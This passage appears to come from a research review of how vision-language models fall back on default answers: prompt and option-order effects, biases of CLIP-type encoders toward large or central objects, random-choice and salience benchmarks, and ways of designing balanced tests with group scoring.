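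Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, used probabilities in this way to study GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL. Each question showed a picture with four descriptions, two of them true, and asked the model to pick a true one. The researchers rephrased the prompt, shuffled the options and reassigned their labels, ten times for each kind of change. They then compared the probabilities from a single prompt with the average over the altered prompts. Wording, option order and labels shifted the probabilities more when the model was less confident.

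Arithmetic may explain part of that result. Adding 0.5 to the score of one of two equally likely answers raises its probability from 50% to 62%, but adding 0.5 to the score of an answer at 99% raises its probability by less than half a point. The same bias can therefore have a larger effect on hard questions. Either way, a prompt is most likely to determine the answer when the model gets little information from the pictures, which may have been the case for the models that scored close to 25% on the pendulum.

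### Right descriptions, wrong answers

Wu and Latecki used their 670 same-or-different questions to test whether models extract the right visual evidence but still answer wrongly. They asked eight models each question directly, and also asked them about one thing at a time, for example "What is the color of the frisbee?" Each of these single questions was asked in a new conversation that did not mention the comparison. A fixed rule then answered "same" if the words in the two replies matched and "different" if they did not. Across the eight models, the rule was right in 66.3% of the 1,679 cases where the direct answer was wrong.

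On a question with two possible answers, a coin toss would also correct half of the errors. The rule can also be right by luck. If a model calls a white frisbee grey and a red dress pink, both descriptions are wrong, but they still differ, so the rule gives the right answer. Wu and Latecki therefore compared the descriptions with the dataset's annotations for the 600 questions where both things were annotated. Where the rule had corrected a wrong answer, both descriptions matched the annotations in 71.6% of cases. The share was 98.2% for pairs that were the same and 61.3% for pairs that differed.

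These figures imply that the models could describe both things correctly in a little under half of the cases they had got wrong. The scoring is strict, because it treats a synonym of the annotated word as a mistake. The result is strong evidence that many of the errors were not failures to recognise the colour or material.

On the same 600 questions, Wu and Latecki cropped both things out of the photograph, enlarged them and placed them side by side, which raised average accuracy only from 68.2% to 69.3%. Drawing boxes around the two things in the original photograph lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, while applying the rule to descriptions of the original photograph raised it to 83.8%. If small size or clutter had been the main problem, the crops should have helped far more. But a pair of crops is an unusual picture, and the strange format could have offset part of the gain from the clearer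 view.

Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias enters when the model decides with the image in view. Their results support this, but to answer correctly, the model has to keep the two objects apart and attach the right colour to each, and it could fail at that without preferring any answer. One of their control experiments suggests that this happens. The models gave the two objects different colours or materials more often when they described both in a single reply than when they described them separately, which lowered accuracy on matching pairs from 71.0% to 61.8%. Some of the bias towards "different" may therefore arise while the model is processing the image, before it chooses an answer.

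The same experiment on the pendulum would need finer descriptions, because CausalVLBench's categories for the light are left, center and right, and a light can move without changing category. An experimenter could ask for a position from 0 to 100 instead, or use only pairs in which the category changes. Inaccurate replies would mean that the model could not detect the movement, so there would be no evidence that its decision was at fault.

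### Familiar answers and altered pictures

Tests with altered pictures of familiar things show how a model's knowledge can produce a default answer. In those tests the familiar answer varies with the subject, but every picture in the pendulum test shows the same scene. If recognising that scene made one answer more likely, the model would favour that answer for every pair, and the result would look the same as a preference for the words "light position".

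Vo and colleagues tested whether the surroundings of an altered object trigger the familiar answer. They removed the background from their pictures, for example by cutting an animal out of its landscape, and asked the same counting questions. Average accuracy rose by 21 points to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell by 41 points to 35.12%, so the background caused much of the effect. But the familiar answers fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, which means that in many cases the models gave a different wrong number instead of the correct one.

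Some of the models' defaults came from the picture rather than general knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked how many marks that cell contained. The models were right 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of the time they gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. The researchers had invented these grids, so the models could not have learned them beforehand. A model can therefore repeat an answer that doesn't reflect the relevant detail but still depends on the rest of the image.

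*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested newer models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Most counts were small, so that few errors would come from difficulty with counting high. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they chose the usual number 77% of the time. Each question had four options, so if they had chosen evenly among the three wrong ones, that figure would have been about 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but reached only 47.5% on the altered ones.

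Alzahrani and colleagues then tested whether the subject's name in the question caused the default answers. They replaced specific names with general ones, so that a question about a parrot became a question about an animal. Accuracy and the share of usual answers barely changed. The researchers infer that the knowledge must come from the vision side of the model.

The experiment doesn't fully support that inference. It shows that the model does not need the name to give the usual answer, because the picture identifies the parrot anyway. The language model could still store the fact that parrots have two legs and retrieve it once the image encoder has identified the bird. When Vo and colleagues instead added the subject's name to the picture as text, accuracy fell by two to six points. The two results are compatible if a name mostly repeats what the picture already shows. Neutral labels in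 the pendulum test would have the same weakness, since the model could still recognise the light and supply the word itself.

Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images had been altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised accuracy by the same amount. Recognising the subject therefore contributes to the default answer, but neither change came close to removing it. The blur was an incomplete test because the shape of a leg or a feather can still reveal what the animal is.

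Neither study's accuracy figures show whether the altered number reached the part of the model that produces the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing or Knowing?*, using three small models and the pictures of altered animals from Vo and colleagues. They trained a separate program to redraw each picture from the values that represent it in the last layer of the language model. The program was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it could not have learned to add extra legs. The models almost never gave the correct number of legs, yet human judges found the altered number in 93.4% to 97.8% of the redrawn pictures, depending on the model.

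The information was therefore still present when the model answered. The model may not have been able to use it, however, because a program trained to redraw images may extract details that the answering process cannot. The redrawn pictures also lost fine texture, so a small shift of the light between two pictures of 96 by 96 pixels might not survive as well as a large feature such as an extra leg.

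### Changing the words and keeping the picture

Asking about the same picture in different words can show whether the wording affects a model's answer. Wu and Latecki asked about each of their 670 pairs twice, once whether the two things were the same and once whether they were different. A consistent model would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. On average, the models gave the same reply to both questions for 31.4% of the pairs.

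The average combines two kinds of default. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the models, contradicted itself on 91.6% of the pairs, so it must have been repeating a word, or the letter attached to it, almost regardless of the question. The other seven models averaged 22.8%. Qwen3.5, which had the strongest lean towards "different", contradicted itself on only 5.7%. It defaulted to the conclusion that the things were different, usually answering "no" when asked whether they were the same and "yes" when asked whether they were different.

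Reversing the question can detect a preference for a word but not a preference for a conclusion. A model would pass the reversal test if it named the light when asked what changed first and avoided it when asked what did not. Its answers could still imply that the light had moved in every pair. To detect this bias, the experimenter would have to compare the answers with the true targets.

The order of the options had a smaller effect. When Wu and Latecki listed "no" before "yes", an average of 11.8% of direct answers changed across six models. This figure measures how unstable the answers were, but not how strongly the models preferred an option in a particular position, because a changed answer does not show which order caused the bias.

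In a September 2026 study, Fang and colleagues altered the wording more subtly, testing five models that filled in a missing word in a caption. They first measured each model's preference without the image. Their score divides the probability of the model's text-only choice by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. A score of 0.99 means that the model assigned its text-only choice 99 times the probability of the correct word.

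The researchers then looked for small changes to a caption that would weaken this preference. In one caption, a girl was smelling a mushroom that a woman was "holding up to her", which they changed to "holding in front of her". They kept a rewording only if it described the same visual details and the model still answered separate questions about the picture correctly. They collected 100 pairs of captions for each model. Weakening the preference could change the word the model filled in, even though the image was the same.

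This is direct evidence that wording can override what a model reports seeing, but it does not show how often that happens, because Fang and colleagues selected the pairs to demonstrate that such cases exist. They also point out that rewording changes the surface of the text as well as the model's preference, so the preference may not be the only cause. Likewise, if replacing "light position" with "lamp location" in the pendulum example made the default disappear, the reason might be only that models rarely produce the new phrase.

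A default answer could affect the separate questions Fang and colleagues asked about the picture. These yes-or-no questions checked whether a model had recognised that the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball. The correct answer was always "yes" for questions that described the picture and "no" for questions that described something misleading, such as the women playing volleyball. When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word it had given from the text alone, it was right on 92.9% and 87.5% of the two sets of "yes" questions but only 16.1% of the "no" questions. Fang and colleagues interpret the low figure as a failure to exclude misleading cues, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern. Including some questions of each kind where the correct answer is "yes" and some where it is "no" would separate the two explanations.

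### What a blank image can show

To find out what a model answers without visual evidence, an experimenter can use a *content-free input*, in which the image is blank, noisy or missing. For the pendulum, the experimenter could keep the whole prompt but show two plain gray squares instead of the pictures. If "light position" were still the most probable answer by about the same margin, the text would be enough to explain the default. If the preference disappeared, something in the pictures would probably be contributing to it, though not necessarily the prominence of the light.

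The main difficulty is that a blank image is an unusual input. Models learn mostly from pictures that show something, and a question about a pendulum makes no sense beside a gray square. The model might refuse to answer, or favour an answer it would never favour with a normal picture. Leaving the images out causes a different problem, because the prompt still refers to two images the model has not received.

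An experiment by Wu and Latecki shows both the value and the limits of using a gray image. They gave seven models the original question along with the models' own earlier descriptions of the two things. Accuracy was 79.9% with the photograph, 86.3% with a gray image of the same size, and 88.1% with no image. The prompt was the same for the photograph and the gray image, so the content of the photograph must have drawn the models away from their descriptions. But the gray image was not exactly equivalent to no image. When the descriptions contradicted a model's direct answer, the model failed to follow them in 27 of 1,054 cases with the gray image and in 2 with no image.

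The bias a model shows when given a gray image may also differ from the bias that affects its normal answers. When Wu and Latecki subtracted the gray-image bias from the models' direct answers, average accuracy fell by about two points. It should have risen if the gray image had correctly measured the bias in those answers.

A strong preference without the image may also have little effect once the model sees the image. Fang and colleagues examined cases in which a model had answered all the separate questions about the picture correctly. Even when the text-only preference for a wrong word was 0.99 or higher, the five models completed the caption correctly in 89.9% to 95.6% of these cases. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points higher when the preference was weaker. The largest gap comes from ten errors in 99 cases against one in 43, and could easily be due to chance. A text-only test shows a model's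 default answer, but not how readily the model gives that answer when it can see the picture clearly.

Comparing several inputs is safer than relying on one. If black, gray and noisy images produce different favourites, none of them can serve as a neutral baseline. For the pendulum, the experimenter can also show the same real picture twice, so that the light is visible but nothing has changed. If the preference for "light position" is stronger with the repeated picture than with two blank ones, seeing the scene has added to it. This input is odd too, because the question assumes a change that did not happen, and a "none" option would alter the answer set. To use only normal inputs, the experimenter can also average each answer's score over ordinary pairs in which each answer is correct equally often, although this average cannot separate the influence of the words from that of the pictures.

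## What is known about the pull of prominent objects

The conjecture about the pendulum's light assumes that noticeable objects influence a VLM's answers more than inconspicuous ones do. Research on image encoders supports this for large and central objects, although the size of the effect varies greatly between tests. The evidence from complete VLMs is more mixed. Some models fail to identify what makes an object stand out to people, and others give an expected answer when the relevant detail is hard to see.

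### What captions teach an image encoder

Many VLMs use an image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or from a similar model such as SigLIP. CLIP also has a text encoder, and each encoder converts its input into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image's embedding becomes more similar to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions.

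Contrastive training rewards an image encoder for recording whatever helps to pick out the right caption. For the caption "a dog on a sofa", it helps to record the dog but not the power socket behind the sofa. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, give an idealised argument that the image and text encoders can also omit some of the caption's content. Suppose that the similarity is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for each of b mismatched captions. The training formula raises e to the power of each similarity, so the score is e/(e + b). If captions described a very large number of independent details, an image encoder and a text encoder that ignored the same few details would still reach these similarities and get the same score, so training would not correct the omission. Real captions are short and their details are related, so the argument shows that omissions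 are possible but not which objects an encoder will omit.

In a sample of 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, a public dataset used to train some versions of CLIP, Abbasi and colleagues found that captions usually mentioned the largest object early. The opening also has extra influence in longer captions. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CLIP further trained on long captions, which typically open with a summary. Its performance at finding the image that matched a caption fell by 9.7% when they swapped the first and fourth sentences, and by 17.1% when they removed the first.

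Encoders usually divide an image into square patches and compute a token for each patch, plus a summary token that becomes the embedding. An object left out of the embedding can still be represented in the patch tokens. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to identify objects from different tokens. The summary token favoured the main objects in a scene, and in all but one of the encoders it represented background objects poorly. The tokens from an object's own region held the most distinctive information about it.

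Many VLMs, including LLaVA, pass the patch tokens to the language model instead of the summary token. A bias in CLIP's embedding may therefore be much weaker in a VLM that uses the same encoder.

### Large objects

To measure the effect of size, Abbasi and colleagues generated about 190,000 pictures containing two to five objects from a set of 72. In one test, each picture had one large object and three small ones, and the researchers looked for the single-object picture whose embedding was most similar to its own. When that picture showed one of the four objects, the object was the large one in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the encoder. Without a size bias, the figure would be about 25%.

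The effect was weaker with photographs from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. The largest of four objects accounted for 37% to 44% of the matches and the smallest for 11% to 15%.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the bias to large objects covering more patches. As evidence, they report that the summary token gives large objects more attention, meaning it weights them more heavily when it combines information from the patches. But they summed the attention over all of an object's patches, so a large object would receive more even if every patch had the same weight.

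The text encoder favoured the object that a caption named first. When a caption listed four objects, the closest single-object caption named the first one in 44% to 71% of cases. Two encoders trained only on text slightly favoured the last object instead. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the image encoder's size bias passes to the text encoder during training, because captions tend to name large objects early. The bias towards the first object grew as training went from 2 to 10 billion examples, but it might also have grown if the text encoder had only learned the usual order of captions.

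Together, the two biases can shift CLIP's accuracy from almost perfect to little better than chance. In one test, it had to choose between a correct caption and one that named an object absent from the image. OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object. It was right 52.2% of the time when both objects came at the end of their captions.

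The pendulum prompt also names the light first. However, VLMs usually replace CLIP's text encoder with a language model, and when a VLM does this, CLIP's text encoder cannot be the cause of its preference.

### Central objects

Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested whether 17 CLIP-type encoders overlook objects away from the centre of an image. They used 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a table or chair. Objects on the furniture were usually near the centre, while those under or beside it were usually further out. The encoder chose among four descriptions, which mentioned the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer) or something unrelated.

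All 17 encoders scored 17.5 to 56.0 points lower when the object was off-centre. But photographs with centred and off-centre objects also differ in other ways, such as how large the object appears. The researchers therefore built a second test in which they pasted a small picture of one object onto a textured background, either in the central cell of a seven-by-seven grid or in the outer ring. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the four encoders with published scores for the smallest objects in the grid.

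| Encoder | Photographs: central | Photographs: off-centre | Grid: central | Grid: off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 31.4 |

The average gap was 36 points in the photographs but only about 3.5 in the grid, so position alone seems to have little effect on recognising a single object. The photographs also contained a table or chair, often near the centre, and models may miss an off-centre object mainly when something else is in the image. The OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 result fits this explanation. The model scored 10.5% on off-centre photographs, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have consistently picked a wrong description, perhaps the one that named only the furniture.

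Chew and colleagues found that the summary token concentrated on the centre, while other tokens still attended to objects near the edge. They then stopped the summary token from attending to itself, so it had to draw more on the patches. Off-centre accuracy in the photographs rose by 8.9 points on average, but central accuracy rose too, and the gap between them shrank only from 36 points to 32. The gap hardly changed in the grid. The intervention improved recognition in general more than it reduced the preference for the centre, so it is weak evidence about what causes that preference.

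### Several objects at once

In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on COCO photographs, which have an average of 2.9 labelled kinds of object. CLIP responded to only about one per photograph. The researchers attribute this to training on captions, which they say makes the encoder concentrate on the most prominent object and treat the rest as context.

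Part of this result comes from the scoring. Chen and colleagues convert CLIP's similarities into probabilities that sum to one across the 80 labels, so at most one label can have a probability above 50%. A model that recognised three objects equally well could give each a probability of at most one third.

Their lists of the easiest and hardest objects suggest that size is not the only factor. The ten objects that CLIP recognised most easily include airplanes, buses and elephants, but also baseball bats. The ten hardest include toothbrushes and spoons, but also refrigerators. Chen and colleagues explain that the hard objects are usually secondary in a scene. A refrigerator, for example, is large but rarely the subject of a photograph.

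CLIP's embedding retains some information about secondary objects. According to *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), an image's embedding becomes less similar to the label of each object as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, it is about as similar to those labels as the embedding of random noise. But *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the embeddings could still identify objects' attributes. Their accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, still well above chance.

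### Four roses and a random choice

RandomBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, tests complete VLMs instead of encoders. It has 200 items, half with images, in which a model must choose at random among equivalent options. Seven models answered each item 50 times without writing out their reasoning. The program sampled answers in proportion to the models' probabilities, so the counts show how strong a preference is, which greedy decoding would hide.

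One item shows a row of four roses that are identical except for a 1% blur at the edge of the third, which is too slight for people to notice unless they compare the roses carefully. The table lists every rose that a model chose at least ten times out of 50.

| Model | Instructions in English | Instructions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | third 44 | third 50 |
| Grok 4 Fast | third 36 | third 25, second 21 |
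| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | third 30, second 18 | third 32, second 15 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | third 28, second 22 | third 25, second 21 |
| GPT 5.1 | third 25, first 15 | fourth 27, second 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | second 37, third 12 | third 26, second 24 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | second 41 | second 29, first 15 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that blurring one rose in the row drew choices to it, most strongly for Claude. However, the blurred rose was third in every version they report. A preference for the middle of the row would also fit these results, since all seven models most often chose one of the two middle roses when the instructions were in English. Most models also favoured C, the third letter, in a text item with four blank options. Blurring each rose in turn would show whether the choices follow the blur or the position.

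Four other items tested small visual differences, and the results varied between models. GPT 5.1 spread its choices over several roses, but it almost always made the same choice when the options differed in brightness. Its randomness score for brightness was close to zero in both languages, but the score does not show whether it chose the brighter option. Every model departed from an even spread on at least one of the five items, but none settled on a single choice on all five. Zheng and colleagues infer that models have no general sensitivity to prominence, and that blur, brightness, opacity and depth of colour affect each model differently.

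An item about position gives even less support to a general pull towards prominent objects. It shows a three-by-three grid with only the top-left cell black. With English instructions, Claude chose the middle-right cell 49 times out of 50. With Chinese instructions, it chose the black cell 35 times. Grok chose the black cell 48 times in Chinese but spread its choices widely in English. Both languages used the same picture, so the black cell's appearance cannot explain the difference.

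Language had a similar effect on a choice between shapes. Claude picked the triangle every time in English but chose a different option in French. The labels also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with Greek letters, Claude chose γ (gamma) in 86% of trials on one item and Grok in 72%. They attribute this to the frequency of γ in scientific writing, but γ is also the third of the four labels, so a preference for the third position could explain it equally well.

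### Why a random choice differs from a question

No answer is correct when a model chooses among equivalent roses, so even a slight preference can decide the outcome. RandomBench is therefore well suited to finding preferences, but it cannot show whether they would still decide the answer when a question has a correct answer and the picture should raise that answer's score.

We can estimate the strength of a preference from the counts. Claude chose the third rose in 88% of the English trials. If the other 12% were split evenly, each of the other roses had a probability of 4%, and the third rose's score was ahead by ln(88/4), or about 3.1. In a question with the same options where a different rose was correct, the picture would have to raise that rose's score by more than 3.1 relative to the third rose's to make it the most probable answer. But the lead may not carry over to such a question,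 because the instruction to choose at random could have produced it.

Models can overcome even larger leads. In the caption test by Fang and colleagues, models that had recognised what the picture showed usually chose the correct word, even when the text alone gave a wrong word a lead of 4.6 or more. So a strong preference among the roses does not imply a default answer in a causal reasoning test.

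### When models miss what people notice

If prominence worked for models as it does for people, models should easily identify an object that stands out. Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) tested this with SalBench in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*. Its 2,514 synthetic images each show a grid of shapes in which one differs from the rest in colour, size or orientation. Its 2,001 photographs each show a group of similar objects in which one stands out. The model must name the feature or features that make the object different.

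The best models did well on the synthetic images but not on the photographs. In zero-shot tests, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 89.2 on the synthetic images and 47.6 on the photographs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.7 and 48.2. These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A model may score low even when it has located the object. In a second version of the test, Dahou and colleagues included the object's coordinates in the prompt, and in a third they drew a red box around it. GPT-4o scored 47.3 and 42.6 on the photographs in these versions, no better than when it had to find the object itself, so its main difficulty was probably naming the difference. Some features are also hard for people to judge. The researchers say this of "focus", which applies when one object is sharper or more blurred than the others.

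A default answer can also score well on the photographs. The odd object differs only in colour in 37% of them, and in colour and something else in another 47%. A model that always answered "color" would name exactly the right features in 37% of the photographs, and its F1 for colour would be 2 × 0.84/1.84, or 91%. Most of the models had an F1 for colour close to this, so their high scores, which Dahou and colleagues present as a strength, are little evidence that they recognised odd colours.

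The clearest case is Idefics2-8B, whose F1 scores are close to what always answering "color" would produce: 92% for colour and below 20% for each of the other six features. The researchers call the model unexpectedly strong because it named exactly the right features in 37.1% of the photographs. GPT-4o did so in 45.2%, only eight points more than always answering "color" would achieve, but its F1 was 30% or more for every feature, so it recognised much more than colour.

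### A score that appears eleven times

On the synthetic images, an average F1 of exactly 17.0 appears eleven times, for models from five families (Phi, LLaVA, VILA, Qwen and InternVL). This could be explained by the models all giving the same answer to every question in these cases. The average is a macro F1, and when a model always gives one answer, its macro F1 depends only on the number of possible answers and how often that answer is correct.

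The dataset's description lists 864 images with an odd orientation, 840 with an odd size and 810 with an odd colour. Always answering "orientation" would therefore score 17.1, "size" 16.7 and "color" 16.2. Judging by the average score alone, the default would appear to be "orientation".

The separate scores for each feature suggest that the default answer was "color" instead. In all eleven cases, the F1 was about 51% for colour and zero, or nearly zero, for the other two features. In ten of them, the model named exactly the right feature in 34.2% of the images. If "color" is the correct answer for that share of images, always answering "color" gives an F1 for colour of 2 × 0.342/1.342, or 51%. Averaging this with zeros for the other two features gives 17.0%.

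This is a lead, not proof, because the published figures do not all agree. According to the dataset's description, colour is the odd feature in 32.2% of the images, not 34.2%. In the eleventh case, the printed exact-match score is 47.5%, which does not fit a constant answer of "color". The breakdown by difficulty supports a constant answer for one of the Qwen models, which was right on every colour image and wrong on all the others. For one of the InternVL results, the same breakdown shows zero accuracy on every feature, which contradicts its other scores. Checking the saved responses would show whether the models gave constant answers.

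Even if the answers were constant, prominence may not be the cause. Ten of the eleven cases had three or five solved examples in the prompt, so the models may have picked up the answer from those. The red box could also have led models to answer "color" in the version that used it, but it cannot explain the six cases without a box. LLaVA's default answer apparently changed with the task. With solved examples, its scores fit a constant "size" when it had to find the odd shape itself and a constant "color" when a box marked the shape.

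The image encoders also had defaults. Dahou and colleagues compared each photograph's embedding with seven sentences, such as one stating that an object differed in colour. Three of the five encoders scored 0.0% when only the most similar sentence counted, although always choosing the colour sentence would have been right for most of the photographs. These three encoders must have almost always favoured features that were seldom correct.

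### Defaults that grow when evidence is faint

A default answer can also depend on how hard the evidence is to see. Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, tested five models on screenshots of web pages with repeated elements, such as a stack of equally wide cards. They resized one element to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of its normal size and removed its value from the page's code. The model had to restore the value from the screenshot and the rest of the code, where every other element was set to 100%.

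The models answered 100%, the value that fitted the pattern, for 69.8% of the altered cards and answered correctly for 21.2%. When the altered element was text in a different font size, which is harder to see, they answered 100% in 80.2% of cases and correctly in 7.9%. They also relied more on the pattern when the change was smaller, when the altered element was first or last in its group, and when the researchers scattered opaque rectangles over the screenshot.

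Imprecise measurement could explain part of this. The models had to answer in multiples of ten, so a model that misjudged a width by ten points could answer 100% when the correct value was 90%, without any preference for the pattern. But such errors should also have produced many other wrong values, such as 110% for a card at 120%. Only about 9% of the answers for cards, and 12% for text, were wrong values other than 100%. Most of the errors therefore look like a return to the pattern.

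Models sometimes made the error even after detecting the difference. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out from the screenshot that a card was about 118% as wide as normal, which rounds to the correct 120%. It then discarded this result and answered 100% to match the other cards. Models that reasoned at greater length relied less on the pattern, but this correlation does not show that the extra reasoning was the cause.

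These results suggest a different explanation for the pendulum. A model might name the light because the change between the two pictures is too faint to identify and "light position" is its default answer. In that case, making the true change larger should weaken the default even if the light stays just as noticeable. If the model names the light because it is prominent, dimming or shrinking the light should have more effect.

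### Prominent to people and to models

The things that stand out to people may not be the ones that influence a model. People would notice the black cell in the RandomBench grid at once, but Claude almost never chose it when the instructions were in English. If the blur did attract Claude to the third rose, a difference that people barely perceive had more influence than an obvious one.

Words in a picture can also outweigh what it depicts. In another RandomBench item, Zheng and colleagues wrote "DOG" across a line drawing of a cat and asked the seven models to name the animal they saw. Six answered "dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. A measure of prominence that used only size, position and contrast would not predict this.

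For the pendulum, the experimenter therefore needs two measurements on the same pictures. The experimenter could show people each picture briefly and ask what they noticed first, to test whether the light is the most noticeable object. For each model, the experimenter could dim or shrink the pendulum and the shadow as well as the light, and compare the effects. If people notice the light first but a model's preference for "light position" stays the same however dim the light is, the light's prominence to people does not explain the model's default.

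## Building a test that a default answer cannot pass

A benchmark designer can stop a default answer from earning a good score without knowing what causes it. They can balance the correct answers, ensure that an object's prominence does not predict the answer, score related items as a group, vary the options and wording, and run baselines that ignore the image. Each measure blocks only some defaults, and each has a drawback.

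### Balance the correct answers

Chapus and colleagues surveyed nine video benchmarks that include counting questions. The three most common counts were the correct answers to between 45.3% (VCBench) and 93.1% (VideoCount) of the items. In VideoCount, the smallest and median counts are both 1, so a model that always answered "1" would be right on at least half of the items. Its errors on the rare large counts would hardly affect its average.

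The researchers' own CountVideoBench has the same number of videos for each count, so any three counts cover only 11.5% of the items, and giving the same answer every time scores 3.8%. Including every number from 5 to 50 would have taken 4,600 computer-generated videos, more than the researchers had the resources to render, so they left out 20 of the 46 numbers. Designers who use existing images usually have to discard items to balance a test. According to *NaturalBench* (2024), balancing the GQA dataset meant discarding more than 90% of the questions collected.

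The answers also need to be balanced within each kind of question, as the early VQA data showed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer example from CV-Bench, where some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while bookcases were closer in none of their 42. A model could answer these questions from the names alone, even if options A and B were each correct half the time. The designer should therefore tabulate the correct answers by question type and by the objects named.

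### Make prominence uninformative

Making each object the correct answer equally often does not rule out a default answer if the most noticeable object differs from picture to picture. Suppose a larger version of the desk test has 400 pairs, and the lamp, cup, book and pen each move in 100 of them. If the photographer tended to stand near whichever object was about to move, the largest object in the picture might be the correct answer in 240 pairs. A model that always named the largest object would score 60%, and its predictions could still be spread evenly across the four objects.

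If the light is the most noticeable object in every picture of the pendulum test, balancing the four targets limits a model that always names the light to 25% accuracy. But the results can't show whether the model favours the light's name or its prominence, because the two always occur together. To separate them, the designer could vary the size, brightness and position of each object independently of the target. Varying only the light, with two levels of each property and four targets, gives 32 combinations, or 960 pairs at 30 per combination. Choosing the properties at random for each pair needs fewer pairs, but chance can leave some imbalance, which the designer should check for.

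The test should also control the amount of visible change. If the light usually moves further than the pendulum, a model can score well by naming whatever changed most. The designer can equalise the distances, but a moving light also changes the shadow, so the target will always be somewhat related to the total amount of change.

A simple program that names the largest, brightest or most central object in each picture can check whether a test rewards these shortcuts. On a balanced test with four answers, the program should score about 25%. Running a model without the images cannot replace this check because, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, a probe that receives only part of the input cannot detect patterns that involve the missing part.

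### Score groups instead of items

The most direct defence is to ask the same question about several similar images that have different answers, and give credit only if the model gets them all right. An early version appears in *Yin and Yang* (2015), where people edited clipart scenes until the answer to a yes-or-no question changed. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that a model that always gives the same answer is right about half the time on such pairs, but never on both scenes.

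To build the second version of the VQA dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed people 24 photographs similar to the original for each question and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. People could not find one for 22% of the questions, such as one asking the colour of a banana, which needed a photograph of a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the new photograph turned out to have the same answer as the original.

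On the balanced data, the accuracy of the previous competition's winning model fell by about six points to 54.2%, and a model given no images fell by about seven points to 41.4%. Pair scores were much more informative. Another model answered 50.3% of individual items correctly but was right on both images in only 13.5% of pairs, compared with about 25% if its errors had been unrelated. It gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs.

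For the pendulum test of Komanduri and colleagues, a group could consist of four pairs with the same first picture, each with a different target. The model would receive each pair in a separate conversation, so it could not use the fact that each answer is correct once. A model that always answered "light position" would get exactly one pair right in every group and never pass. A model that guessed uniformly would pass a group with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256.

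The table compares three ways of scoring such groups. The squared score takes the share of items the model gets right in each group, squares it, and averages the results over groups. All rows except the first assume that errors within a group are unrelated.

| Model | Individual items | Squared score | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "light position" | 25% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Uniform guesser | 25% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
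| Earlier invented model that named the light for 64% of pairs | 34.2% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Right on 60% of pairs for every target | 60% | 42.0% | 13.0% |
| Right on 80% of pairs for every target | 80% | 68.0% | 41.0% |
| Right on 95% of pairs for every target | 95% | 91.4% | 81.5% |

Under the all-or-nothing score, a model that always gives the same answer cannot pass, but the score also gives little credit for partial ability. A hypothetical model that is right on 60% of the pairs passes only 13% of the groups, which is almost the same as a guesser's score, even though the model has some ability to identify the target.

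NaturalBench shows how this works with real models. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and the answer to each question differs between the photographs. The last column is the individual accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the expected group score if every item is equally hard and errors are independent.

| | Individual items | Both photographs right for a question | All four right | Expected from individual accuracy |
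|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2% | 14.0% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
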